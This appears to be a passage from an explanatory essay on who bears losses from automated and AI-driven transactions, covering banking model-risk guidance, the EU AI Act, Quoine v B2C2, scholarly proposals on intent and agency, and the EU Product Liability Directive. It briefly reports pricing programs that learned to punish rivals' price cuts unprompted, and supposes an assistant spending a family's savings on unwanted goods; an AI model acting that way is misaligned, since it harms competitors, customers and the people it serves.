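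On 17 April 2026 the three US federal banking regulators replaced their guidance on models with a looser version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the FDIC, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a large bank's credit scoring model but not to a language-model agent that pays the bank's suppliers. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)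 reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about the excluded systems.

The British Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles include independent validation and procedures for restricting or adjusting a model that performs badly. They are expectations, not statutory rules, but a bank that ignores them can expect its supervisor to object.

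### Whether the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Such a system must log events automatically, and the firms that supply and use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. People must be able to override its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, so a button that left a hedge half in place would be badly designed.

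But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading, so these duties don't apply to a trading program merely because it uses AI. The list does include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect financial fraud. It leaves out loans to companies. The bank's model for personal loans in the earlier example is therefore covered, but the wholesaler's ordering program is not.

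The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them just before that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Credit scoring systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products that already have their own safety rules has until 2 August 2028. Until the 2027 deadline, a European lender has to log its model's decisions only where another law requires it, though it would be unwise to wait.

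### Quoine v B2C2

None of these rules settles which party to a bad trade bears the loss. The best-known judgment on that question comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there and also placed orders on it, so that customers always had prices to trade at. B2C2 was a trading firm whose program, written by its director Maxime Boonen, traded without human involvement.

On 19 April 2017, when one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin, B2C2's program sold about 309 ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market price. It received about 3,092 bitcoin instead of the about 12 it would have received at the market price.

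The trouble began when Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several of its systems, which caused its own program to lose its price data and stop placing orders. With hardly any orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's. Boonen had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when his program could see too few other orders to work out a sensible one.

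Quoine's chief technology officer noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. But under Quoine's terms a completed order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Broadly, a party can escape a contract it entered by mistake if the other party knew about the mistake and took advantage of it. Two programs had made these contracts while no human on either side was aware of them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

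In February 2020 the Court of Appeal found for B2C2 on the contract claim by four to one. The majority reasoned that because the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to do, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and that he meant to profit from this. The judges found no such knowledge. They added that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

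Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it artificial to decide the case by what a programmer had in mind beforehand. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have let the reversal stand.

### Would the test work for a learned model?

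The majority's test depends on the program being deterministic, but that doesn't rule out learned models. The wholesaler's small model is deterministic, since the same inputs always give the same quantity. The test was workable in Singapore because Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin himself and could explain why in court. If a learned model had set that price, nobody would have chosen it, so the court could not have asked anyone why they did.

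A court that applied the test anyway would rarely find the required knowledge, and the firm that understood its model least would be the safest from a claim. A defender of the majority could reply that the relevant period runs until the contract is made, so the court can also consider what people learned from trials and monitoring. If B2C2's staff had seen a model quote absurd prices whenever data ran short, and had left it running in the hope that someone would trade at those prices, they would have had the required knowledge. This reply helps with firms that monitor their models, but it gives other firms a reason not to monitor theirs.

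Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it applies to the trade instead of the programmer, so it doesn't matter how the program set its price. Its weakness is uncertainty. A price 250 times the market price is obviously a mistake, but one 30 per cent too high might be a mistake or a bad bargain. Traders who can't tell which of their trades will stand may be reluctant to rely on any unusually good one.

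The wholesaler would still be bound by her beer order under either test. The brewery charged its normal price, and neither its staff nor any other reasonable supplier would think an order for 1,300 crates in a heatwave was an error. She would have a better case if the program had ordered 130,000.

### Intent, causation and agency

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that the problem extends well beyond contracts, because many legal tests depend on what a person intended or could have foreseen. Fraud and market manipulation generally require intent, and negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm. Someone who gives a model the goal of making a profit may neither intend nor foresee the method it learns. The pricing programs, for example, learned to punish a rival's price cuts although nobody had told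 them to.

Bathaee would keep the usual liability tests where a model only assists a person who makes the decision. Where the model acts autonomously, he would make liability depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it. A firm that let an opaque model trade without limits could then be liable even without intent. He opposes strict liability, which would make the firm pay no matter how careful it had been, because he fears that only large companies could bear the risk.

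His argument about intent is stronger than his argument about causation. An investigator can rerun a model's decision with one input changed, which no court can do with a human trader. Opacity mostly removes foreseeability, but a firm may not need to predict the particular failure. For example, anyone could have foreseen that a model without a price check might order too much.

Supporters of strict liability can also use Bathaee's concern about small firms to argue for their own position. If a small firm can't afford to pay for the harm its trading model does, the people harmed bear the loss, even though they had no say in whether the firm used the model. Judges might also struggle to apply Bathaee's scale, because how opaque a model is depends on who is trying to understand it, and they would have to decide whose understanding counts.

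In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), law professor Lauren Henry Scholz examines agreements in which an algorithm determines what a party owes, either by negotiating the terms or by filling in a gap later. She sees little difficulty with simple algorithms, because they are just tools for carrying out somebody's wishes. But a black box may agree to terms that nobody at the firm anticipated, which makes it hard to find a person who intended them. Scholz proposes treating such a program as a "constructive agent". Its agreements would bind the firm because the firm chose to act through it, much as a buyer's purchases bind the employer who sent the buyer to market.

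One objection is that the law doesn't need to treat programs as agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, already provides that programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Another objection is that a program can't really be an agent, because it has no money or duties and so can't be sued for exceeding its instructions, as a human buyer can. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

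Agency law is still useful here because it has long dealt with agents who exceed their authority. An employer is generally bound if her own conduct gave the other party reason to believe the agent had authority, but not if the other party knew of the limit. Suppose the wholesaler had told the brewery in writing that her program may not spend more than 10,000 euros on an order. The brewery could then hardly insist on payment of 11,700. If she had kept the limit to herself, she would probably have to pay. This rule seems a sensible way to divide the loss, and it gives her a reason to tell suppliers her limits in advance, as signed payment mandates do.

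### Product liability

After paying the brewery, the wholesaler might want to recover her money from the company that made the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive might seem to help her. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold.

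The directive makes proof easier in several steps:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
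4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The third step suits learned models because a claimant can show that a result was probably wrong without explaining how the weights produced it. Manufacturers keep one defence that may matter here, which is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, though member states can restrict this defence. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a company could not use the defence just because its own engineers hadn't looked.

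However, the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is what most bad transactions cause. It compensates individuals for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data is used for professional purposes. If a home assistant deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them. If it spends 5,000 euros of their savings on goods they didn't want, they probably can't claim the money back under the directive. The directive doesn't cover a refused loan either, even if the model discriminated against the applicant, who would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have eased proof in other claims for damages, but withdrew it in 2025.

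The wholesaler can't claim compensation under the directive because her loss is financial and the beer was for her business. She can still sue the model's supplier for breach of contract, but software contracts often limit such claims to the fees the customer has paid. If hers does, and she has paid 100 euros a month for a year, she could recover at most 1,200 euros, a third of the value of the spoiled beer (3,600 euros).
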